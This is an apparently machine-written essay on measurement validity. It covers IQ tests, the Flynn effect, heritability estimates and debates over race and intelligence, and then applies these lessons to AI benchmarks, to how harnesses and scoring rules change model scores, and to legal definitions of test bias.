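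Binet's scale first gained acceptance because its results agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl trusted the scale over the teachers. If three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would look for what was distorting the child's schoolwork or the teachers' opinion. They compared this with the thermometer, which people first checked against their sense of touch and later preferred to it. The comparison overstates the case for IQ, because physicists also had a theory of why mercury expands when heated, whereas psychologists had no agreed theory of why test scores correlate.

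Cronbach and Meehl also saw that good evidence may fail to persuade people who define a trait differently. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, the same data can validate a test for one and refute it for the other. Similarly, someone who thinks creativity is part of intelligence can accept every correlation in the IQ literature and still deny that the tests measure intelligence, and more data of the same kind will not change that person's mind.

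### The Flynn effect

The dispute became harder to avoid in 1984, when the political scientist James Flynn looked at studies in which the same people had taken an old and a new version of an IQ test. They scored higher on the old version, because its norm sample had set a lower average. From such comparisons Flynn calculated that white Americans had gained nearly 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978. He soon found similar gains elsewhere, including about 20 points in 30 years among Dutch men called up for military service. (American courts have had to decide whether to correct old scores for this in death-penalty cases.)

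Taken literally, the American figure means that the average person in 1932 would have had an IQ of about 86 by 1978 standards. Few people believe that their grandparents' generation was that unintelligent. Flynn concluded in 1987 that the tests measured something only weakly related to intelligence, since the Netherlands had not seen the large increase in geniuses that its scores implied. The gains were also uneven. On the main American test for children, scores on questions about what two things have in common rose by about 24 points between 1947 and 2002, while arithmetic scores rose by about two. Flynn later suggested that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort the world into abstract categories, which is a real skill but narrower than intelligence.

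The g factor cannot settle this because it is derived from correlations, which depend only on differences between people. If every person's vocabulary score rose by ten points, all the correlations in the table above would stay the same. A test can therefore rank people born in the same year quite well and still give a misleading comparison with people born 50 years earlier. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues found support for this in five data sets, where a shift in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains, so the tests did not work in quite the same way for both generations.

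### Prediction without a theory

One defence of IQ tests is that they make useful predictions, whatever they measure. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Krakauer cites evidence that g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. If an air force can choose better pilots with a test than with an interview, it has a good reason to use the test even if psychologists never agree about g.

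I think this defence works for a use that someone has checked, and American courts have asked for that kind of evidence when a hiring test excludes more of one group than another. The defence gets weaker the more a new use differs from the one that was checked. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a counsellor usually has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has correlated it with test scores, and then needs some idea of what the test measures. The outcome used to check a test can also be faulty, since a test that predicts supervisors' ratings may be predicting their prejudices.

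Test scores can also become worse predictors once people prepare for the test. A school can still learn something from the scores if coaching improves schoolwork too, but if coaching raises only the scores, the old correlation no longer applies to coached pupils. AI developers have far more opportunity to coach than any school does, since they choose the data their models learn from.

### What AI benchmarks measure

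Few people who build AI benchmarks have done the work that Cronbach and Meehl described. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 conference papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78 percent of the papers included a definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, which leaves about 41 percent with a widely accepted one. Only 53 percent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In one of the paper's examples, benchmarks reuse questions from mathematics exams that ban calculators. The numbers in those questions are easy to work with, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles larger ones.

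These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. A benchmark can also work well even if its paper leaves out the evidence. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude, partly from this review, that many benchmarks are largely useless, but a count of missing evidence can't show that.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the benchmarks themselves by running 53 models on 56 of them. They kept 48 benchmarks for the main analysis, after removing some that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer format, and compared how these ranked the models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings should agree with one another more than with rankings from knowledge benchmarks, but often they did not.

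Two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if they had the same format, such as written answers graded by another language model. This effect was about twice as large as the effect of measuring the same concept. Campbell and Fiske had warned that tests can agree because they share a method.

The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias, but that label may be wrong. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. The label matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

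Some benchmarks did pass. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them in nearly the opposite order to tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, as the designers intended. The failure to separate reasoning from knowledge is also less serious than it sounds, since the two are correlated in people as well. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing benchmarks, and a strong general factor would make almost any two capability benchmarks look alike.

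### A general factor in AI scores

AI scores have such a factor, and it looks stronger than the human one. Krakauer reports that it accounts for 66 percent of the variation in scores in an earlier study of 591 models, and for 90 percent in his own sample of 19. He finds that it has weakened since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but only four models from that period had the scores he needed, so the decline may be due to chance.

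A high percentage may simply reflect improvement over time. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20 and 30 on a coding test, and 30 and 20 on a law test. Two models from 2025 score 70 and 80 on coding, and 80 and 70 on law. Within each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at law. Across all four models, the correlation is 0.92, because scores on both tests rose between 2023 and 2025. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age at about the same date. Pooling AI models from several years is like putting Flynn's recruits from 1952 and 1982 in one sample.

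Model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one large set of scores appeared to be mostly a stand-in for size. Thomson's explanation could also apply to AI models. They learn from much of the same internet text, so their scores could rise together without any single reasoning ability behind them.

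Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything beyond this general factor. He used a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, but only 96 configurations had scores on every benchmark. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the benchmarks' shared variation, and scores on it correlated closely with release dates. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6 percent, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true drop could be zero.

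Zhu then ran two tests of the economic benchmarks, with conflicting results. In the first, he looked for a separate economic factor and found none by the rule he had set in advance. In the second, he held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The average therefore loses a little information, but the three factors' advantage disappeared when he used a different family of prediction methods. The three factors also predicted the other benchmarks better, so the missing information is not specifically economic. A company choosing between two models released in the same month has a reason to look at the separate scores, but there is not yet a good reason to call economic ability a distinct capability.

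### Human tests for AI

Another approach starts with a theory of human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. They adapt human tests for each ability and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means AGI.

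This at least gives people something definite to argue about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the approach highly for specifying exactly whom the AI has to match, and notes that the systems tested in 2025 fell short. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when someone prompts it should count.

The theory does not specify how to combine the abilities, either. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. A system that scores 90 in one area and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30, because the geometric mean is more sensitive to low scores. Choosing between them means deciding how much strong mathematical ability should make up for poor memory.

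Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to the whole idea. A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm may display a number, they write, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists work out what a test score means by studying how people answer, and those findings need not hold for an AI model. What the test would need is measurement invariance:

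$$F(X \mid \xi, \text{group}) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

Here *X* is the score, ξ is the underlying trait and *F* is the distribution of scores. In words, two test-takers with the same amount of the trait should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Wicherts found that IQ tests did not meet this condition even when the groups were different generations of people.

Their clearest example comes from personality tests. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreeing with "I am talkative" raises a person's extraversion score, while agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A model that answers 4 to both statements scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, for an average of 3. That is close to the human average, so the model appears about as sociable as a typical person, even though it only repeated the same answer.

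Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends human theories as a starting point. People who hear that a model can reason will understand the word as they would for a person, so researchers should begin with that meaning and revise the network where models differ. This is a good reply to calls to ban human concepts from AI testing, but Freiesleben accepts that someone must check whether the relationships found in humans hold for models.

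The objection also does not apply to every use of a human test. A model that answers 90 percent of the questions on a law exam correctly can answer those questions, barring contamination. The objection applies when someone infers from the score that the model could do a lawyer's job. People who pass the exam tend to have other abilities, such as remembering what a client said last week, but a model may pass without them.

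### Values in the choice of tasks

Validating a test, however well, doesn't explain why researchers chose to measure that ability. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values influence both that choice and the choice of evidence for validity. To show that an IQ test predicts success, a researcher has to decide whether success means school grades, income or something else. AI researchers make the same kind of decision when they choose whether a benchmark should predict how well a model does at, say, writing software or caring for the sick.

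Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham propose getting around this in human intelligence research by studying g, whose boundaries come from statistics rather than anyone's opinion of what intelligence should include. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level of ability, that researchers still disagree about the narrower levels, and that practical uses influence which results seem important.

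A better reply from defenders of g is that different sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other. If psychologists who disagree about which tasks matter still rank people almost identically, their values can hardly be affecting the ranking much. This is strong evidence against the idea that testers can get whatever ranking they want by choosing the tasks. But it covers only tasks that psychologists thought worth including, and it doesn't show that the ranking should decide who gets a school place.

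The reply is weaker for AI, despite the strong general factor, because many disputes are about the size of a gap as well as the order. For example, CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag depended on the weight given to each field. Statistics can't determine how much hacking should count relative to mathematics. But if CAISI publishes its weights and the separate scores, critics who prefer different weights can recalculate the gap.

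## Heritability estimates and the conditions behind a number

CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag can change without a change in any model, and the heritability of IQ can change without a change in anyone's genes. Heritability is the share of variation in a trait, in one population under its existing conditions, that is associated with genetic differences:

$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P} = \frac{V_G}{V_G + V_E}$$

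Here *V_P* is the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. *V_G* is the part associated with genetic differences, and *V_E* covers everything else, from schooling to lucky guesses on the day of the test. (The two add up this simply only if genes and environments act independently of each other.)

Heritability is calculated only from differences between people, so a heritability of 60 percent does not mean that genes supplied 60 of someone's 100 IQ points. It also doesn't measure how far genes determine a trait. The philosopher Ned Block gives two examples in *How heritability misleads about race*. Genes give people ten fingers, but the heritability of the number of fingers is low because most of the variation comes from accidents. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it went with having two X chromosomes.

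### Estimating heritability from twins

The classic method compares identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let *c²* be the share of variance that comes from whatever twins in one family have in common, such as their parents' income. The correlations between twins should then be

$$r_{\text{identical}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

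Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives the formula named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

If IQ scores correlate 0.85 between identical twins and 0.60 between fraternal twins, heritability is 2 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.50. The shared environment accounts for 0.35 of the variance, and the remaining 0.15 comes from measurement error and experiences that only one twin had.

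Anyone using Falconer's formula has to assume that identical twins don't get more similar environments than fraternal twins do in ways that affect IQ. Suppose they do, and *c²* is 0.45 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. A true heritability of 0.40 would then produce the same two correlations, and the formula would still give 0.50.

Another assumption is that parents don't choose partners who resemble them. If they do, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. If the twins share 60 percent instead of 50, the same correlations would imply a heritability of 0.625, so this error makes the estimate too low rather than too high. Researchers also have to assume that genetic effects simply add up, that genes and environments don't interact, and that twins are like everyone else, and they can't test any of these assumptions with only two correlations.

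### Why equal environments raise heritability

Take a population in which *V_G* and *V_E* are both 100, so that heritability is 50 percent. The government then makes schools, diets and health care much more equal, and *V_E* falls to 25:

$$h^2 = \frac{100}{100 + 25} = 0.80$$

The genes have not changed, but the standard deviation of the scores has fallen from about 14 to 11. People's scores have become more alike, and a larger share of the remaining differences is genetic. The rise in heritability from 50 to 80 percent does not show that schools no longer matter, because making schools more equal can itself raise heritability.

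If the government instead improved everyone's environment equally and all scores rose by ten points, neither variance would change and heritability would stay at 50 percent. This is why the large gains Flynn found between generations are compatible with high heritability within each generation.

### Jensen's argument and Lewontin's seeds

Jensen supported his 1969 verdict on compensatory education by arguing that IQ tests measured a real and socially important ability and that about 80 percent of the variation in it was heritable. That estimate relied partly on Cyril Burt's twin data, which psychologists later stopped trusting. Jensen then called it "a not unreasonable hypothesis" that genes were strongly implicated in the average gap between Black and white Americans (quoted in Dissent's *Race and IQ*).

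The 80 percent heritability estimate is little reason for pessimism about education, because it describes the range of environments that children already had. A new or much larger programme may fall outside that range. In 1982 Michel Schiff and his colleagues reported on a small group of French working-class children adopted by better-off families. Adoption appeared to raise their IQs by about 14 points.

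In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1970, the population geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the inference from heritability within groups to genetic differences between them. In his example, a grower takes two handfuls of seed from one sack of genetically varied corn. The grower plants the first in a uniform medium with every nutrient the plants need, and the second in another uniform medium with too little nitrate and no zinc. Every plant within a plot has the same environment, so all the differences in height there are genetic and heritability is 100 percent. But the difference between the plots' average heights is entirely environmental. Plants need so little zinc that a chemist could easily overlook its absence and conclude that the second handful was inferior seed.

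Jensen replied in the same journal that this was a straw man, since he had never claimed that heritability within groups proves anything about the difference between them. He argued that high heritability within groups makes a purely environmental explanation of the gap less likely, and supported this with a calculation. If heritability within each group is 0.8, the environmental variance of IQ is 0.2 × 225 = 45, and its standard deviation is about 6.7 points. For environment alone to produce a 15-point gap, the groups' average environments would have to differ by 15 / 6.7 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations. Jensen found a difference that large implausible.

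This argument is better than the one Lewontin's seeds refute, but it isn't strong. By the same arithmetic, Flynn's American gain of nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978 would need an environmental improvement of about 2.1 standard deviations, and genes can't have changed much in 46 years. The comparison is imperfect because the tests didn't work in quite the same way for both generations. The argument is also sensitive to the heritability it assumes. At 0.5, the environmental difference it requires falls to 1.4 standard deviations.

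It also treats the environments of the two groups as points on one scale. Lewontin's missing zinc was on a different scale because it varied between the plots but not within them. Racial discrimination could be a factor of that kind. Jensen's defenders objected that nobody had identified such a factor. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but the lack of it did not show that the difference was genetic. Block accepts for the sake of argument that IQ is 60 percent heritable among white Americans, but still calls it fallacious to infer a genetic difference between groups.

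### Social class and heritability

Lewontin's 1974 essay *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, reprinted as Lewontin (2006), makes a more general objection. If two men each build part of a wall, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall is due to each. Similarly, suppose children with two different sets of genes all score 90 in poor homes, but in well-off homes those with one set score 100 and those with the other score 120. Heritability is then zero among the poor and 100 percent among the well-off, so there is no single "effect of genes" for a study to find.

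Eric Turkheimer and four colleagues reported a milder version of this pattern in *Socioeconomic status modifies heritability of IQ in young children* (2003). They analysed the IQ scores of seven-year-old American twins, many from families near or below the poverty line. According to Education Week (2003), heritability was 0.1 in the poorer families and 0.72 in the better-off ones. Turkheimer told Education Week that genes "start to take over" once a child has an adequate environment.

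Later studies have only partly confirmed this. Turkheimer's *SES by Heritability Interactions for Intelligence* reports that the effect seems to replicate in American samples but not in others. Ken Hanscombe and colleagues (2012) studied British twins and found that social class changed the influence of the shared environment but not that of genes. Even the American evidence is mixed, since David Figlio and colleagues (2017) found no such pattern in the school test scores of a large sample of Florida twins and siblings.

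Perhaps poor children in Europe are less deprived than poor children in the United States, and the finding depends on the country. This is plausible, but one could explain away almost any failed replication this way. The explanation would be more convincing if someone measured deprivation first and predicted where the effect would appear.

### Twin estimates and genome-based estimates

Twin studies give higher heritability estimates for older people. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated the heritability of general cognitive ability at 41 percent at age nine, 55 percent at 12 and 66 percent at 17. The newest studies use DNA and mostly produce lower estimates.

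The largest study is *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used whole genomes from 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a British medical database. None were close relatives, but some pairs shared slightly more DNA than others. If such pairs are also slightly more alike in a trait, researchers can estimate how much of the trait's variation is associated with the measured DNA. For scores on a short reasoning test, the estimate was 33 percent. The estimate from relatives in the same database was 41 percent, and the difference could be due to chance.

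Both estimates may be well below 66 percent partly because the test is short, with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. When people took it again some years later, their two scores correlated only about 0.65. The formula counts random error as environment, which lowers heritability. Dividing by 0.65 to correct for this error gives roughly 50 percent from the genomes and 62 percent from the relatives, which is close to the twin figure. The correction is probably a little too large, since some people's reasoning changes over several years. About 40 percent of the participants never completed the test, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

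Other explanations are harder to separate. Wainschtein and colleagues left out variants found in fewer than one in 10,000 copies of the genome, and their method counts only additive genetic effects. Twin estimates may also be too high, because identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins do. Shared environments can inflate estimates from unrelated people too. Wainschtein and colleagues' estimates for reasoning and education were too high before they corrected for birthplace, because people from the same part of Britain share both distant ancestors and local conditions.

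Studies of siblings can avoid this problem. Siblings share half of their varying DNA on average, but by chance some pairs share more than others. If the pairs who share more DNA are also more alike, their family background can't be the reason. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev compares the British result with a study of siblings by the genetics company 23andMe and academic collaborators, and with an Icelandic study that used parents' DNA for a similar purpose. All three give an average heritability of about 30 percent, but that average covers many traits, and the estimates for individual traits are often very uncertain, so we can infer little about IQ from it.

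Scott Alexander observes in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing* that both sides of the argument about twin studies welcomed the British study. Across 34 traits, DNA accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, which seems to vindicate the older methods. But the average heritability was only 28 percent, which sounds like a defeat for anyone who expected 50 to 80 percent.

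The gap between twin and genome estimates shows that a figure for "the heritability of IQ" is incomplete without the test, the age group and the method. The gap doesn't mean genes are unimportant, since 33 percent on a two-minute test is well above zero. It also has no bearing on differences between ancestry groups, because everyone in the British sample had European ancestry.

### Why agreement on the formula did not end the dispute

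The two camps agree on more than their tone suggests. Most researchers on both sides now accept that IQ is partly heritable within the populations they have studied, that many genes with tiny effects are involved, and that the heritability estimate would be different in a different environment. They also agree that high heritability doesn't make a trait unchangeable, and that heritability within groups can't by itself explain a gap between them. Jensen conceded the last point in 1970, but the same argument came back in 1994 in Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's *The Bell Curve*.

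The sociologist Aaron Panofsky looked for the reason in how behaviour geneticists organised their field. In *Misbehaving Science* (2014), he describes it as an archipelago of groups from psychology, psychiatry, animal research and elsewhere that had little reason to answer to one another. After 1969, many behaviour geneticists who doubted Jensen's claims about race still defended his right to make them, and they came to treat criticism of him as an attack on everyone in the field. Many of the sharpest critics worked in other fields or left behaviour genetics. Those who remained had few ways to enforce a shared standard for what a heritability estimate could support, and provocative claims still brought their authors attention.

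Panofsky's account explains why a technical point could be settled and then ignored, which a simple story about political bias does not. But it can't be the whole explanation, because until researchers could read DNA cheaply, they had no good way to check the assumptions behind twin studies. Even a well-run field would have kept disagreeing about how high heritability was.

### One AI model, several scores

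AI scores, like heritability estimates, depend on the conditions under which they were measured. People usually report an AI score as a property of the model, just as they used to report heritability as a property of IQ. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer moves. A model plays through a harness, the software that connects it to the games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in one harness and 70.3 percent in another, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the second harness with 81.2 percent, so which model is best at these games also depends on the harness.

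The benchmark's owner published more detail about the earlier GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, every company's model has the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets long. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

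| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in one harness and less than one point in the other. This is Lewontin's bricklaying problem again, because how much of the score is due to effort depends on the harness.

OpenAI complained about the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound because its own products use both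 settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a standard setup without company-specific settings makes comparisons fair, which is also true. A buyer of OpenAI's product needs the score with OpenAI's settings, while someone comparing companies on equal terms needs the score from the standard setup.

Outsiders then got a much higher score from the same model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. It scored 95.35 percent on the public games. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again at higher effort and kept the better result. This retry rule explains part of the increase from 13 percent, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

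Comparing scores from different setups also distorts progress between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the unpublished games in the standard harness. Comparing that with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent attributes to the new model an improvement that came partly from the harness. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a dramatic improvement. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model came out, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, but OpenAI centered its launch on the higher one.

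### One set of answers, several scores

Even when the setup stays the same, the scoring rule can change the result. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. Suppose a model gets one question right five times out of six. The chance that a single answer is right is 5/6, or 83 percent. The chance that at least one of four answers drawn from the six is right is 100 percent. The chance that all four are right is

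$$\binom{5}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} \approx 33\%$$

If all four questions in a family went like that, the chance of getting all four right would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1 percent.

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 86 percent when they had to answer a question correctly all 16 times. The stricter rule also widened the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points under the stricter rule. Neither score can be calculated from the other, because the relationship between them depends on whether mistakes cluster on the same questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would imply only about 70 percent under the stricter rule. It actually scored 92.4 percent, because it mostly failed the same few questions repeatedly.

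The strict rule suits a company that wants to process invoices without checking them. A mathematician looking for a proof needs only one success in many tries, provided a computer can check the proof. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide unreliability, and their results support this, but the 86 percent figure is also easy to misread. They kept only questions that at least one of several older models had got wrong, so the figure doesn't measure the share of everyday tasks that models get right. They also have no equivalent figure for people. Individual volunteers got 91 percent on the first question of each family, but they didn't see the variants or answer repeatedly.

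A heritability estimate describes conditions that history has already set, whereas an AI evaluator chooses the conditions and can usually run the test again under others. This makes it easier to flatter a model, but also easier to publish the results that would expose the flattery. To make a score interpretable, a report has to state at least:

- the exact model version, its reasoning effort and the computing budget for each task;
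- the harness, including the tools it provides, what the model remembers between steps and who designed it;
- where the tasks came from, how the evaluators selected them and whether the developer could have seen them;
- the number of runs and how the score combines them, including any retries;
- who or what graded the answers, and how refusals, unfinished answers and cheating counted (refusals alone cost Claude Opus 5.5 more than four points under the strict rule in Humanity's First Exam);
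- how people did on the same tasks, with what tools and in how much time, if the report compares the model with people;
- the margin of error, since Gemini 4 Neon's lead of five points over Gemini 4 Carbon on the same exam was smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

A report can state many of the conditions behind a score in one sentence. For example, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games in the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 98.6 percent with OpenAI's own memory settings, for about $17,000.

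## Biased tests and the courts

The same score may mean different things for different groups of people, even when a report states every condition behind it. American judges have faced this problem since the 1960s, because Black applicants and pupils failed many employers' and schools' tests far more often than white ones. Psychologists could give a judge different answers about whether a test was biased, depending on which definition of bias they used.

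### Three definitions of bias

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the main definitions of test fairness to the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed racial discrimination by employers and by schools with federal funding. In 1968, Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the nonprofit behind the SAT college entrance test, defined a test as biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for members of some group.

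In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike proposed judging how people use a test instead. He considered selection fair if the number of people selected, divided by the number who would have succeeded, was the same for every group.

Item bias is a failure of measurement invariance in a single question, meaning that people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group.

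Suppose that an employer tests 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that we somehow know how everyone would do in the job, including the people who fail the test:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 60 | 20 |
| Pass and would succeed in the job | 48 | 16 |
| Fail the test | 40 | 80 |
| Fail but would succeed in the job | 12 | 24 |
| Would succeed in total | 60 | 40 |

By Cleary's definition this test is unbiased. In both groups, 80 percent of the people who pass would succeed, and so would 30 percent of those who fail, so the same result predicts the same chance of success in either group. By Thorndike's definition the selection is unfair, because group A gets 60 jobs for 60 people who would succeed, while group B gets 20 jobs for 40 such people.

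The employer could meet Thorndike's standard by also hiring 20 people from group B who failed, chosen at random. But 14 of those 20 would probably do badly in the job, and none of the 40 people in group A who failed would be hired, even though their prospects are just as good.

Suppose that in both groups, 90 percent of the people who pass the test answer a particular question correctly, and 30 percent of those who fail do. If we use the test result as the measure of ability, the question is unbiased, even though 66 people in group A get it right and only 42 in group B do.

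Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. He worked out how strongly test results may correlate with group membership under each definition. In the example, success in the job correlates 0.20 with group membership and 0.49 with the test result, which gives:

| What counts as fair | Required correlation between group and test result |
|---|---|
| Equal prediction (Cleary) | 0.20 / 0.49 = 0.41 |
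| Proportional selection (Thorndike) | 0.20 |
| Equal average results for equally successful people | 0.20 × 0.49 = 0.10 |
| Equal average results for the groups | 0 |

The actual correlation is 0.41, so the test meets only Cleary's definition. The first three requirements coincide if the test predicts success perfectly or if the groups are equally successful, but either is rare in practice. Cleary's definition is also awkward because it allows a less accurate test to have a larger gap between groups and still count as fair.

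Cleary applied her definition to students at three colleges and found little evidence that the SAT mispredicted Black students' grades. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted slightly higher grades than Black students went on to earn. By her definition, that is a bias in favour of Black applicants. Critics could reply that the grades were biased too, and comparing scores with grades cannot rule that out.

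Most testing experts came to prefer equal prediction, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993). The commission rejected the common assumption that a test is biased if groups get different average scores, because the gap may have a real cause, such as worse schools. It accepted checks for item bias only on tests that had already passed Cleary's check for equal prediction. Researchers checking for item bias usually use the total score as the measure of ability, so if every question is equally unfair to a group, none of them stands out.

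A court cannot use statistics to decide which definition to apply. An employer who wants a productive workforce has reason to prefer Cleary's, but a capable applicant from group B has reason to object, since the test rejects 24 of the 40 capable people in that group and only 12 of the 60 in group A. By the mid-1970s, leading researchers had said openly that the definitions contained value judgements. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that work on new definitions mostly stopped after 1976, with no agreed method for deciding whether a test was fair.

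### Griggs and the duty to show a link to the job

The U.S. Supreme Court used none of these definitions in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black employees at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act's employment rules took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the better-paid departments to have a high school diploma and pass two tests. It later let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, including the Wonderlic, a test of general intelligence.

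The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. In a separate case, federal officials had found that 58 percent of white test-takers and 6 percent of Black test-takers passed a set of tests that included the two transfer tests.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, so an appeals court let the tests stand. The Supreme Court ruled that intent was not required. If a test excludes Black applicants at a much higher rate, the employer has to show that it is related to the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its tests were. A vice president testified that the company believed the requirements would generally improve the workforce, but white employees hired earlier without diplomas or tests were performing well and getting promoted. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a test must "measure the person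 for the job and not the person in the abstract".

Lawyers call this kind of claim disparate impact. A rule that looks neutral excludes one group much more than another, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a motive. Under *Griggs* a gap in pass rates doesn't prove that a test is biased, but it obliges the employer to produce evidence. The employer in the example above would have to defend its test, since group B passes at a third of group A's rate, but it would have a good defence because people who pass are much more likely to succeed. Duke Power had no study showing this for its tests and lost, so the case did not settle how good such a study has to be.

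### Larry P. and the purpose of a test

That question came up in *Larry P. v. Riles* (1979), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. California's schools used IQ tests to help decide which children to put in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. These classes taught little academic material, and few children got out of them. Black children made up 10 percent of the state's pupils but about 25 percent of the pupils in these classes. Their parents sued in 1971, and the trial produced more than 10,000 pages of transcript.

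Federal regulations required schools to use tests that had been "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used". California argued that IQ scores predict how well children will do at school. Judge Robert Peckham answered that an employer may turn away someone who is likely to do the job badly, but a school is supposed to teach children who are doing badly. Poor results in a class that barely teaches reading and arithmetic also cannot confirm that a child was rightly placed there.

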